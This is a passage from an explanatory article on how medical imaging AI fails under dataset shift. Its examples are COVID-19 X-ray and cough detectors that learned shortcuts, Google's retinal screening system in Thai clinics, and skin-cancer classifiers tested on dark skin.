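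Even the external AUCs may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in images from hospitals they had not trained on. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them from the front instead of from behind. A network that associates this view with COVID-19 could do well at any hospital where COVID-19 patients are sicker than the rest, and an external test there would not expose this shortcut. The researchers infer from the size of the drop in AUC and the shortcuts that remained that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. They did not measure the share directly.

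### A review of the 2020 literature

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) examined how common such problems were in studies that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. A search for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 found 2,212 studies. Screening the titles and abstracts left 415, and reading the full texts left 319.

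The reviewers then removed papers that did not describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. A deep learning paper had to satisfy eight items from CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. A paper using older methods needed at least 6 of 36 points on the Radiomic Quality Score. Only 61 papers passed (62 in the 2021 journal version). The reviewers assessed these with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in a prediction model's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

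The reviewers judged 54 of the 61 papers to have a high risk of bias in at least one of these areas, and could not rule it out for the other seven. Sixteen papers used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, often without mentioning the patients' ages. Forty-seven tested their models only on internal data. Another used a supposedly external test dataset that already contained its training data. This was a particular risk with what the reviewers call "Frankenstein datasets", which people had combined from other datasets and released under a new name.

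Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. The University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, a news release about the review, applies this conclusion to more than 300 models. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the team assessed bias only in the papers that passed the documentation check. The reviewers caution that excluding a paper was not a judgement on the quality of its algorithm.

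### Matching on symptoms in a study of voice recordings

Other researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues counted 93 papers reporting that this could work, 44 of them with a score above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 had tested positive, as part of the British government's pandemic response.

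Their best classifier used recordings of a spoken sentence rather than coughs, and it had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split of the data. The researchers then built a test set that matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and reported symptoms. On this set, detecting that someone sounded ill no longer helped the classifier, and its AUC fell to 0.619.

Recruitment explains much of the difference. Many volunteers came from the national testing programme, which mostly tested people because they had reported symptoms. In the study, the correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66, compared with an estimated 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. The classifier could therefore score well by detecting audible symptoms that people could have reported.

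The matched AUC measures what a recording adds to age, gender and symptoms. It does not estimate how accurate the classifier would be in ordinary screening, where infected people do have more symptoms than others. For that, Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set resembling the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of the rest:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
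| Audio alone | 0.733 |
| Symptoms, age and gender | 0.757 |
| All of these together | 0.787 |

A questionnaire did slightly better than the recording, and combining the two helped a little. Even the remaining 0.619 may not reflect a sound specific to COVID-19, because infected and uninfected people could also have differed in unreported symptoms or in where they recorded themselves.

### Whether hospitals used the detectors

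There is little evidence that these detectors were used on patients. DeGrave said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tended to publish directions for building their models instead of the trained models, so his team had to build its own versions. Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers rather than commercial products, so their conclusion does not show what hospitals may have bought.

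*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) cites two prospective studies that went beyond stored images to test COVID-19 X-ray tools, one in emergency departments. A prospective study can run a model on new patients without showing their doctors the output, so this alone does not establish that anyone relied on the tools. None of the experiments above shows that a shortcut in a COVID-19 detector harmed a patient. By contrast, the sepsis alert that went out of service during the pandemic was already part of hospital care.

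### Speed, scarcity and better-controlled studies

Researchers had good reasons to hurry, because laboratory tests were scarce in some places while X-rays were cheap, fast and widely available. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* adds that reading X-rays for COVID-19 with high specificity required radiologists with more than ten years of experience, which made automation attractive. Two European radiology societies nevertheless advised strongly against using X-rays as the first-line test. James Rudd, a joint senior author of the Cambridge review, said there was "such a hunger for information" early on that some publications were no doubt rushed.

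This defence justifies the small number of COVID-19 images better than the choice of negatives. Researchers who compared sick adults with small children could have used more than 100,000 downloadable NIH X-rays in place of the children's images. It was also quick to check whether a model could recognise the source of an image, as Maguolo and Nanni showed in April 2020 with public data and an old network.

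Studies with better data reported lower scores at the time. Maguolo and Nanni describe a team in Lombardy that trained on its own X-rays of 250 infected and 250 healthy people and obtained an AUC of 0.80 on a separate test set. A Spanish team reported accuracies of 97% for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones, and its network could not detect infection in people without symptoms. Severity matters here because the GitHub collection drew on publications, which, as Roberts and colleagues point out, probably over-represent severe and unusual cases.

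DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. Collecting more images is not a reliable fix on its own, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, and a larger dataset would contain the same shortcut if its positive and negative images still came from different sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports tests with networks that each detect one irrelevant property of an image. Differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

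When COVID-19 images are scarce, the images a network is first trained on also matter. Sophie Crawford Haynes found in experiments that networks first trained on other chest X-rays lost less accuracy on new datasets, and depended less on regions outside the lungs, than networks first trained on everyday photographs.

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* describes a later model for emergency departments that detected COVID-19 in X-rays better than the human readers in the study. It also flagged 17 of 38 X-rays from infected patients that a radiologist had originally marked as normal. These flags are useful only if the model flags a much smaller share of normal-looking X-rays from uninfected people.

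## Google's retinal screening system in Thai clinics

Unlike most of the COVID-19 detectors, Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy was used on patients at check-ups, in Thai clinics from late 2018. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. The system was about as accurate as specialists, but during fieldwork it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade.

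### Screening before the system

Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and grade each image on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, three stages of non-proliferative retinopathy (mild, moderate and severe), and proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow. Graders also look for diabetic macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy usually need referral to an ophthalmologist.

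*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists. Half of these doctors work in Bangkok. The health ministry set up a national programme in 2013 to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients, but it reached fewer than half each year. According to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, the programme is free and uses one photograph of each eye, taken without drops to widen the pupil.

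Nurses made the first assessment, and many could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically had the results one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually waited days for a reply. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks. Google's system was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes.

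The system combines the outputs of ten neural networks. They estimate the grade of retinopathy, whether there is macular oedema that needs referral, and whether the photograph is good enough to judge each condition. Each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold to make a decision.

### The test on gradable photographs

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran the system on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 Thai health regions. The system's training images came from other populations, so this was an external test. They compared it with the 13 people who graded photographs for the programme, one in each region. The results for moderate or worse retinopathy on 25,326 gradable photographs were as follows:

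| | System | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Specificity | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93.4% | 95.9% |

The adjusted figures correct for a shortcut in the reference standard. Retinal specialists mainly reviewed photographs on which the system and the regional grader disagreed. Where the two agreed, the researchers generally accepted the shared grade as correct, so a case that both missed counted as healthy. They estimated the effect by having specialists check a random 5% of the agreements. After the adjustment, the system was still more sensitive than the regional graders, but its estimated sensitivity was more than ten percentage points lower than before.

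The study started with 29,943 photographs, but the researchers excluded 4,595 of them (15%) as ungradable because the grader, the system or both had judged them too poor to assess for retinopathy. They also excluded patients with other retinal diseases that interfered with grading, and they acknowledge that these exclusions may have inflated the system's measured performance.

An earlier preprint of the study, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), gives the system's own rejections. It rejected 11% of the photographs for retinopathy and 15% for macular oedema. Specialists then reviewed samples of the photographs on which the system and the graders disagreed about quality:

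- The system had rejected 603 for retinopathy that the graders accepted. The specialists agreed with the system on 547 of them (91%).
- The system had rejected 689 for macular oedema that the graders accepted. The specialists considered 493 of them (72%) good enough to grade.
- The system had accepted 379 for retinopathy that the graders rejected. The specialists considered 224 of them (59%) ungradable.

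The quality check was therefore too strict for macular oedema. For retinopathy, its rejections were mostly justified, though it accepted some photographs it should have rejected.

### Fieldwork in eleven clinics

Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). They watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses who performed them about their work. The visits took place alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy, in which patients had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

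Nurses had hoped to learn from the system and use its results to support their own readings. Several were frustrated that doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues.

The system often gave no result. MIT Technology Review reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Some photographs had blurs or dark areas that might hide a part of the retina needed for a diagnosis. Without eye drops, a pupil opens wide only in a dark room, so a brightly lit clinic tends to produce darker pictures of the retina. The cameras also varied, and *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels in the Thai programme. Observation and interviews could identify such causes but not measure how many rejections each one produced.

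Under the original protocol, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses resented the referrals most when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit the image. The preprint's figures suggest that they would often have been right to object to a rejection for macular oedema, but less often to one for retinopathy.

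Slow internet connections caused another delay, because the system processed photographs on remote servers. At one clinic, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the nurse could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. This delay came from uploading the photographs rather than from dataset shift, so a more robust model would not have prevented it.

When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

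### Rejections instead of wrong diagnoses

The system's developers had trained it on high-quality images, but many photographs from the clinics were of lower quality. This is a shift in P(x), the distribution of images. The pneumonia networks described earlier scored every X-ray, so a shift could directly cause wrong answers. Google's system did not grade images that fell below a quality threshold, so much of the shift led to missing results instead.

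A simple calculation shows how this can leave accuracy intact while making the system much less useful. Let s be the sensitivity and t the specificity on accepted photographs, and let r be the share of patients whose photographs the system rejects. If the clinic refers all of those patients, and rejection has nothing to do with disease, then for the whole screening process

sensitivity = r + (1 − r)s

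specificity = (1 − r)t

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs referral, and both s and t are 95%:

| | No rejections | One in five rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Referred because the system detected disease | 140 | 112 |
| Referred because of a rejected photograph | 0 | 200 |
| Healthy patients referred | 45 | 216 |
| Patients with disease not referred | 5 | 4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity on accepted photographs | 95% | 95% |

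Rejections more than double the number of referrals, and nearly five times as many healthy people have to travel. The process misses slightly fewer cases, but only if every patient makes the second trip. If none of the patients with rejected photographs made it, the process would find 76 of the 100 cases instead of 95. An evaluation that used only gradable photographs would show 95% sensitivity in every scenario.

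In practice, image rejection and eye disease are related. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that people with ungradable photographs had a mean age of 72 and were older than those whose screening succeeded. Of 3,567 people with ungradable photographs, 62% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable photographs again. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* notes that programmes usually refer patients with ungradable images because about half of them have some significant eye problem. The human readers in that study rejected between 3% and 27% of images, so a rejection rate of one in five is high but within the range for human readers.

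Lowering the threshold would have reduced rejections, but the system would then have graded photographs in which signs of disease might not be visible. A wrong "no retinopathy" result is more dangerous than an unnecessary trip, because the patient goes home reassured. Rejections are also easier to notice than wrong diagnoses, because a clinic can count them the same day.

### Accuracy in the same clinics

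*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study at nine primary care sites in the Thai programme. The paper came out two years after the fieldwork was published, but the study ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and was apparently the accuracy study that Beede's team had worked alongside. Its results therefore don't show that Google had fixed the problems by 2022.

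The study included 7,651 eligible patients. The system gave its recommendation in real time, and as a safeguard a regional retina specialist also read each image. The researchers then compared both with the judgement of a panel of retina specialists. The results for vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema) were as follows:

| | System | Specialists reading the same images |
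|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Only the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.024). The 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about three times as wide as a simple calculation for 7,651 patients would give, so the panel probably graded only some of the patients.

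The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed and people already known to have advanced disease. Of those included, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, low visual acuity or an ungradable image. According to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*, the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this study, leaving them without an automated result. The range presumably reflects differences between sites.

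In a comment published with the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept that the system detects disease well but call its advantages for care delivery "implied but unproven". For example, the study had not established whether patients are more likely to attend a referral if they hear about it on the spot. Yuan and Lee also point out that the second readers were retina specialists, whom the national programme does not normally use as graders, so specificity might be lower with ordinary graders. More screening would also do little good if there were too few specialists to treat the patients it found.

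### Licensing and later tests

Google has since licensed the model to Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra for use in India and Thailand. In *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, Google says the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide and that the partners aim to provide 6 million more over ten years at no cost to patients. The partners still needed local regulatory approval at the time of the announcement. The screening figures don't measure whether fewer people go blind.

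Little has been published about how the model performs in routine use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about such algorithms in general. The study examined about 1% of the photographs from the system's use at Aravind Eye Hospital in India. It was not independent, because Google employees co-wrote it and Aravind had been a research partner from the start.

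Independent comparisons of retinal screening systems have found large differences between products. The *Retinal Physician* review describes a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In a later test on 201,438 screening visits in London, eight systems approved for sale in Europe detected 83.7% to 98.7% of referable cases and wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of visits by patients with no visible retinopathy. The review gives no separate result for Google's system in either test.

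The English evaluations used a different workflow from the original Thai one. In the English workflow, a photograph that the software marks as positive goes to a human grader, so a false positive takes up the grader's time but does not by itself send the patient to another clinic.

### Model, workflow or successful pilot

*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company deeplearning.ai, interpreted the fieldwork as showing that the technology was not yet working well in production. That fairly describes what nurses experienced, but the prospective study rules out the explanation that the system had lost its ability to recognise disease.

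A person can sometimes read a photograph that the model rejects, which is a weakness in the model. Google later advised, in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, that training data should reflect the diversity of real-world data, including its quality. But much of the burden on patients came from the rule that a rejected photograph meant an automatic referral, and Google changed that rule without retraining the model. Under the amended protocol, eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, though she gives no figures.

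The project largely worked as a pilot. Patients had consented, specialists checked the system's readings, and Google published the problems before the system was in wide use. But the researchers could have anticipated the rejection rate. When they planned the retrospective study, they assumed that 20% of photographs would be ungradable, so they raised the minimum number of patients from 6,112 to 7,450.

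## Skin-disease classifiers on dark skin

In 2022, researchers tested three skin-cancer classifiers on photographs of biopsied lesions and found that all three missed most of the cancers on dark skin. The usual explanation, that developers train such models mainly on pictures of light skin, is probably part of the cause. But the light-skinned and dark-skinned patients in the test also had different kinds of cancer. Dermatologists, whose opinions often serve as training labels, missed more of the cancers on dark skin too. The classifiers also gave every image a score, unlike Google's retinal system, which refused to grade poor photographs.

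### Skin types in the image collections

Skin datasets mainly contain clinical photographs, taken with an ordinary camera or phone, and dermoscopic images, taken with a dermatoscope. A dermatoscope is a lit magnifier that cuts reflections and shows structures just below the skin's surface. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive and HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images, are both dermoscopic. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) reports that current models rely heavily on these two sources and that dark skin is significantly underrepresented in them. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) report in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* that no public benchmark before theirs had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin.

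Fitzpatrick 17k, which Groh, Harris and colleagues released in 2021, is more varied. It has 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases, DermaAmin and Atlas Dermatologico. Two to five annotators judged the skin type in each picture, according to *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022). They were not dermatologists. The collection still has far more light skin than dark. Of the 3,230 images with extra annotations, 1,524 show light skin, 1,198 medium and 424 dark, according to *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026). The collection also contains many near-duplicates, and removing them leaves 11,394 images. If they are kept, a random split can put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, which inflates the test score.

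Patients with dark skin are also scarce in the data used to test models. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) criticizes a system whose validation data had less than 3% of cases with the second-darkest skin type and a single case with the darkest. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that 96% of the 435 participants in PROVE-AI, a prospective study of melanoma detection, were White. Skin type is often unknown. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025), Rikhye, Loh and colleagues used cases from clinics around San Francisco and had no skin type for 536 of them. Of the 1,480 with a known type, 63 (4%) were in the two darkest categories.

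### Skin type and skin colour

Nearly all of these figures use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, pale skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, deeply pigmented skin that rarely burns. Researchers usually count types I and II as light and types V and VI as dark.

The scale began as a way to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, as *CIRCLe* (2022) explains, and some skin types do not fit it. An annotator can see skin colour in a photograph but not whether the person burns. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes that comparative studies have questioned the scale's validity and repeatability. If annotators miscategorise people at random, each category contains a mixture of skin types, and a real accuracy gap between light and dark skin looks smaller than it is.

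One alternative is the Monk scale, a set of ten shades designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk and published by Google in 2022. It describes colour directly, although someone still has to match the shade by eye. Another is to calculate colour from the pixels. The individual typology angle uses the lightness L\* of a patch of skin and its position b\* on a scale from blue to yellow:

angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

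Lighter skin has a larger angle. The method's weakness is that pixel values also depend on lighting. Skin with L\* = 65 and b\* = 18 has an angle of 40°, but a shadow that lowers L\* to 55 and leaves b\* unchanged reduces the angle to 16°. In an audit of face datasets, *Fairness is in the details* (2025) found that higher Fitzpatrick types had lower average angles, but the same angle could occur in several types.

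### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Daneshjou and colleagues collected 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so every diagnosis is based on tissue examined under a microscope. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from in-person visit notes and photographs, which is more reliable than judging it from one photograph. The set has 208 images of skin types I–II (49 cancers), 241 of types III–IV (74 cancers) and 207 of types V–VI (48 cancers).

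To make the light and dark groups comparable, the researchers tried to match each dark-skinned patient with a light-skinned patient of the same sex, within ten years of the same age, who had the same diagnosis made within the same three-year period. They matched on date because phone cameras had improved. Three dermatologists rated the photographs and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups.

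The researchers tested three classifiers that separate benign from malignant lesions. ModelDerm was available online, and its developers had trained it on White and Asian patients. DeepDerm was the researchers' own version of a well-known 2017 network that had matched dermatologists in an experiment. They trained the third classifier on HAM10000. Each classifier kept the threshold chosen on its original test data, as a commercial product would.

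| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on original test data | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUC, all 656 images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AUC, types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUC, types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity, types I–II | 41% | 69% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, types V–VI | 12% | 23% | 6% |
| Specificity, types I–II | 75% | 38% | 99% |
| Specificity, types V–VI | 89% | 68% | 99% |

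On dark skin, ModelDerm flagged 12% of the cancers and 11% of the benign lesions, so its flags did almost nothing to distinguish the two. DeepDerm flagged a larger share of the benign lesions (32%) than of the cancers (23%). For both classifiers, the difference in sensitivity between light and dark skin is statistically significant. The AUC evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals for light and dark skin overlap for all three classifiers.

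The HAM10000 network classified nearly every lesion as benign, regardless of skin tone. It still ranked lesions better than chance, as measured by AUC, so its threshold was wrong for the new images. Its developers had set that threshold using dermoscopic images, whereas the Stanford pictures were taken about six inches from the skin, usually with a phone.

Most of the overall loss is unrelated to dark skin. ModelDerm's AUC was 0.64 on light skin, about 0.3 below its original score, and another 0.09 lower on dark skin. The other two networks' scores also fell more between their original data and light-skinned Stanford patients than between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. One likely reason is that doctors had found every benign lesion in the set suspicious enough to biopsy, which makes the test harder than one with many obviously harmless moles. A change of hospital is a less likely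 reason in DeepDerm's case, because its training data included images from the same sites, as Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the study.

### Common and uncommon cancers

The light-skinned and dark-skinned groups matched well on the ratio of benign to malignant lesions but less well on the kind of cancer. When the researchers could not find the same diagnosis in a light-skinned patient, they accepted a similar one. They classed each disease as common or uncommon, roughly according to whether it affects at least 1 in 10,000 people. Common cancers such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The uncommon cancers in the dataset include mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that can look like a rash, and Kaposi sarcoma.

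The published sensitivities are enough to work out how many cancers of each sort ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a panel of three dermatologists detected:

| | Light skin, common | Light skin, uncommon | Dark skin, common | Dark skin, uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 of 42 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 16 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm | 30 of 42 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 32 |
| Dermatologists | 39 of 42 | 2 of 7 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 32 |

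These counts allow a rough division of the gap in sensitivity. Let w(d) be the share of a group's cancers that are of kind d, and s(d) the share of those that the reader detects. With subscripts L for light and D for dark skin, the gap is

Σ [w_L(d) − w_D(d)] s_L(d) + Σ w_D(d) [s_L(d) − s_D(d)]

The first sum is the part of the gap in sensitivity due to the different mix of cancers. The second is the part that would remain if the mix were the same on light and dark skin. If ModelDerm had faced the dark-skin mix but detected each kind of cancer as often as on light skin, its sensitivity would have been about 25%. The mix therefore accounts for 16 of the 28 percentage points in its gap. For the dermatologists it accounts for 34 of 44 points, but for DeepDerm only about 7 of 46, because DeepDerm was much worse at detecting common cancers on dark skin than on light skin.

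These estimates are fragile because they depend on seven uncommon cancers on light skin. If ModelDerm had caught two of the seven instead of one, its gap would be about 30 points, and the mix would account for only about 9 of those points. But the AUCs for common diseases alone broadly agree with these estimates. ModelDerm had 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark, DeepDerm had 0.64 and 0.55, and the HAM10000 network had 0.75 and 0.62.

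### Fine-tuning on the new images

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on 60% of the Stanford images, used 20% to choose the final version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they had no access to its weights. DeepDerm's average AUC was 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's averages were 0.74 and 0.77, respectively. On dark skin, both networks did better than the panel of dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.62.

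This is good evidence that these networks can learn to recognize cancers on dark skin, but weaker evidence that a lack of dark-skinned training images caused their earlier errors. The new training images also came from the same clinics as the test images and showed the same uncommon cancers in the same style of phone photograph, and any of these similarities could have helped. Fine-tuning once on only the light-skinned Stanford images and once on only the dark-skinned ones would have separated these explanations better.

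The researchers also tried three training methods meant to make a network work equally well across groups. None narrowed DeepDerm's gap, and with CORAL the AUC on dark skin was 0.45. The researchers concluded that the problem was the lack of diverse data. But the original training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers had to group them by source and by whether the lesion was malignant instead of by skin type.

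### Too few images

If a shortage of images is the cause, a network should be most accurate on the skin types most common in its training images, even when the diseases are the same. In 2021, Groh, Harris and colleagues trained a network on some of the Fitzpatrick 17k skin types and tested it on the others. It was most accurate on skin types similar to those it was trained on.

In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained one model on light skin and another on dark skin to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, using 150 images for each. The light-skin model had higher sensitivity and specificity, according to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin* (2025). The sets were small enough that the difference could come from which images happened to be in them,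 but the result still counts against the idea that only the number of images matters.

### A different mix of diseases, and diseases that look different

When the mix of diseases causes the accuracy gap, the gap should shrink once researchers compare light-skinned and dark-skinned patients with the same diagnosis. Much of ModelDerm's gap disappears in this comparison. Giving the model images of unfamiliar diseases should also produce a similar loss of accuracy in light-skinned patients.

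A gap that remains within a single diagnosis can arise because the disease looks different on dark skin. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin, as Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Eczema (atopic dermatitis) tends to be red on light skin and purple on dark. P(x | y) therefore differs between the groups, so correcting for prevalence cannot fix the problem. Such a gap should vary by disease and could even reverse, as it did among the dermatologists whom Groh and colleagues tested with photographs. Their first diagnosis was correct less often on dark skin by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease and 18 for atopic dermatitis. But their lists of up to three diagnoses were more accurate on dark skin for lichen planus,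 a rash whose textbook violet colour is more common there.

### Unreliable labels

Many developers have dermatologists label images by eye because most lesions are never biopsied, but these labels can miss more cancers on dark skin. On the Stanford images, a panel of three dermatologists, deciding by majority vote, detected 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. (The paper's main text gives 72% and 59%, but the p-value it reports fits only the 84% and 40% figures.) This result measures the labels the panel would have supplied for training, not how dermatologists perform in a clinic, because the panel saw only a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination.

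Suppose a model learns to reproduce such labels perfectly. Its sensitivity would be 100% on all skin when tested against the same dermatologists' opinions, but 84% on light skin and 40% on dark skin when tested against biopsies. Unreliable labels therefore produce a gap that appears only when researchers switch to a better reference standard. Testing the model at a new hospital would not reveal the gap if doctors there also labelled the images by eye.

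The disease labels in Fitzpatrick 17k have not been confirmed by biopsy. Two dermatologists checked 504 of its images and considered 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the labelled disease and 3.4% mislabelled, according to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024).

### Studies that found little or no gap

Rikhye and colleagues tested a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions. Its developers had trained it on 41,290 cases. The researchers ran it on about 2,250 stored cases from 22 clinics that had supplied no training data, and counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions.

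| | Correct in first three |
|---|---|
| Internal test | 82.6% |
| New clinics, photographs by clinicians | 73.6% |
| New clinics, photographs by patients | 70.7% |
| Clinicians' photographs, resampled to match the training mix of conditions | 83.6% |
| Patients' photographs, resampled in the same way | 79.1% |

The new clinics had more skin infections and fewer cases of eczema, acne and moles than the training data. Resampling the cases to undo this difference removed all of the drop in performance on clinicians' photographs and most of it on patients' photographs. Skin type, age and sex were not significantly associated with errors.

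The result about disease mix is convincing, but the result about skin type is much less so. With 63 patients of types V and VI, the margin of error on the model's accuracy is about 11 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a substantial gap. Dermatologists also determined the correct answers from the same photographs, so the comparison could not show whether their labels were less accurate on dark skin. Google funded the work and its employees took part.

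The study also found that retraining the model with a random 20% of the new cases raised its accuracy on clinicians' photographs only from 72.6% to 74.2% in the cases left for testing. Choosing the 20% to favour conditions that had been rare in the training data raised accuracy to 83.7%, and retraining just the final layer worked equally well.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease using public data. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of four networks, which they left unchanged. One was a conventional network trained on images of cancers from ISIC and HAM10000. Two, DermLIP and MONET, were vision-language models, which learn from skin images paired with text. The fourth, DINOv3, had learned from ordinary photographs. The researchers used the Stanford images to measure the effect of skin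 tone, and SCIN, an American collection of 6,517 images with varied skin tones and mostly rashes and infections, to measure the effect of disease.

The cancer network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancers and 0.21 on the conditions in SCIN. DermLIP, which was trained on a wider range of diseases, fell from 0.52 to 0.36. On the Stanford images, the gap between the best and worst skin-type groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four networks. The worst group differed between networks, with the cancer network doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

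Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone in this setting. Their data support the claim that unfamiliar diseases cause a large drop in performance, since images of the same condition barely clustered together in the cancer network's internal features. The comparison with skin tone is weaker because the test had only 55 to 77 images per skin-type group, few enough that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst of the three groups. The researchers also treat the Stanford groups as having broadly the same diagnoses, although most of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon and most of those on light skin were common. Sorting lesions into benign and malignant is also a different task from sorting rashes into seven categories, so the sizes of the two drops are not directly comparable.

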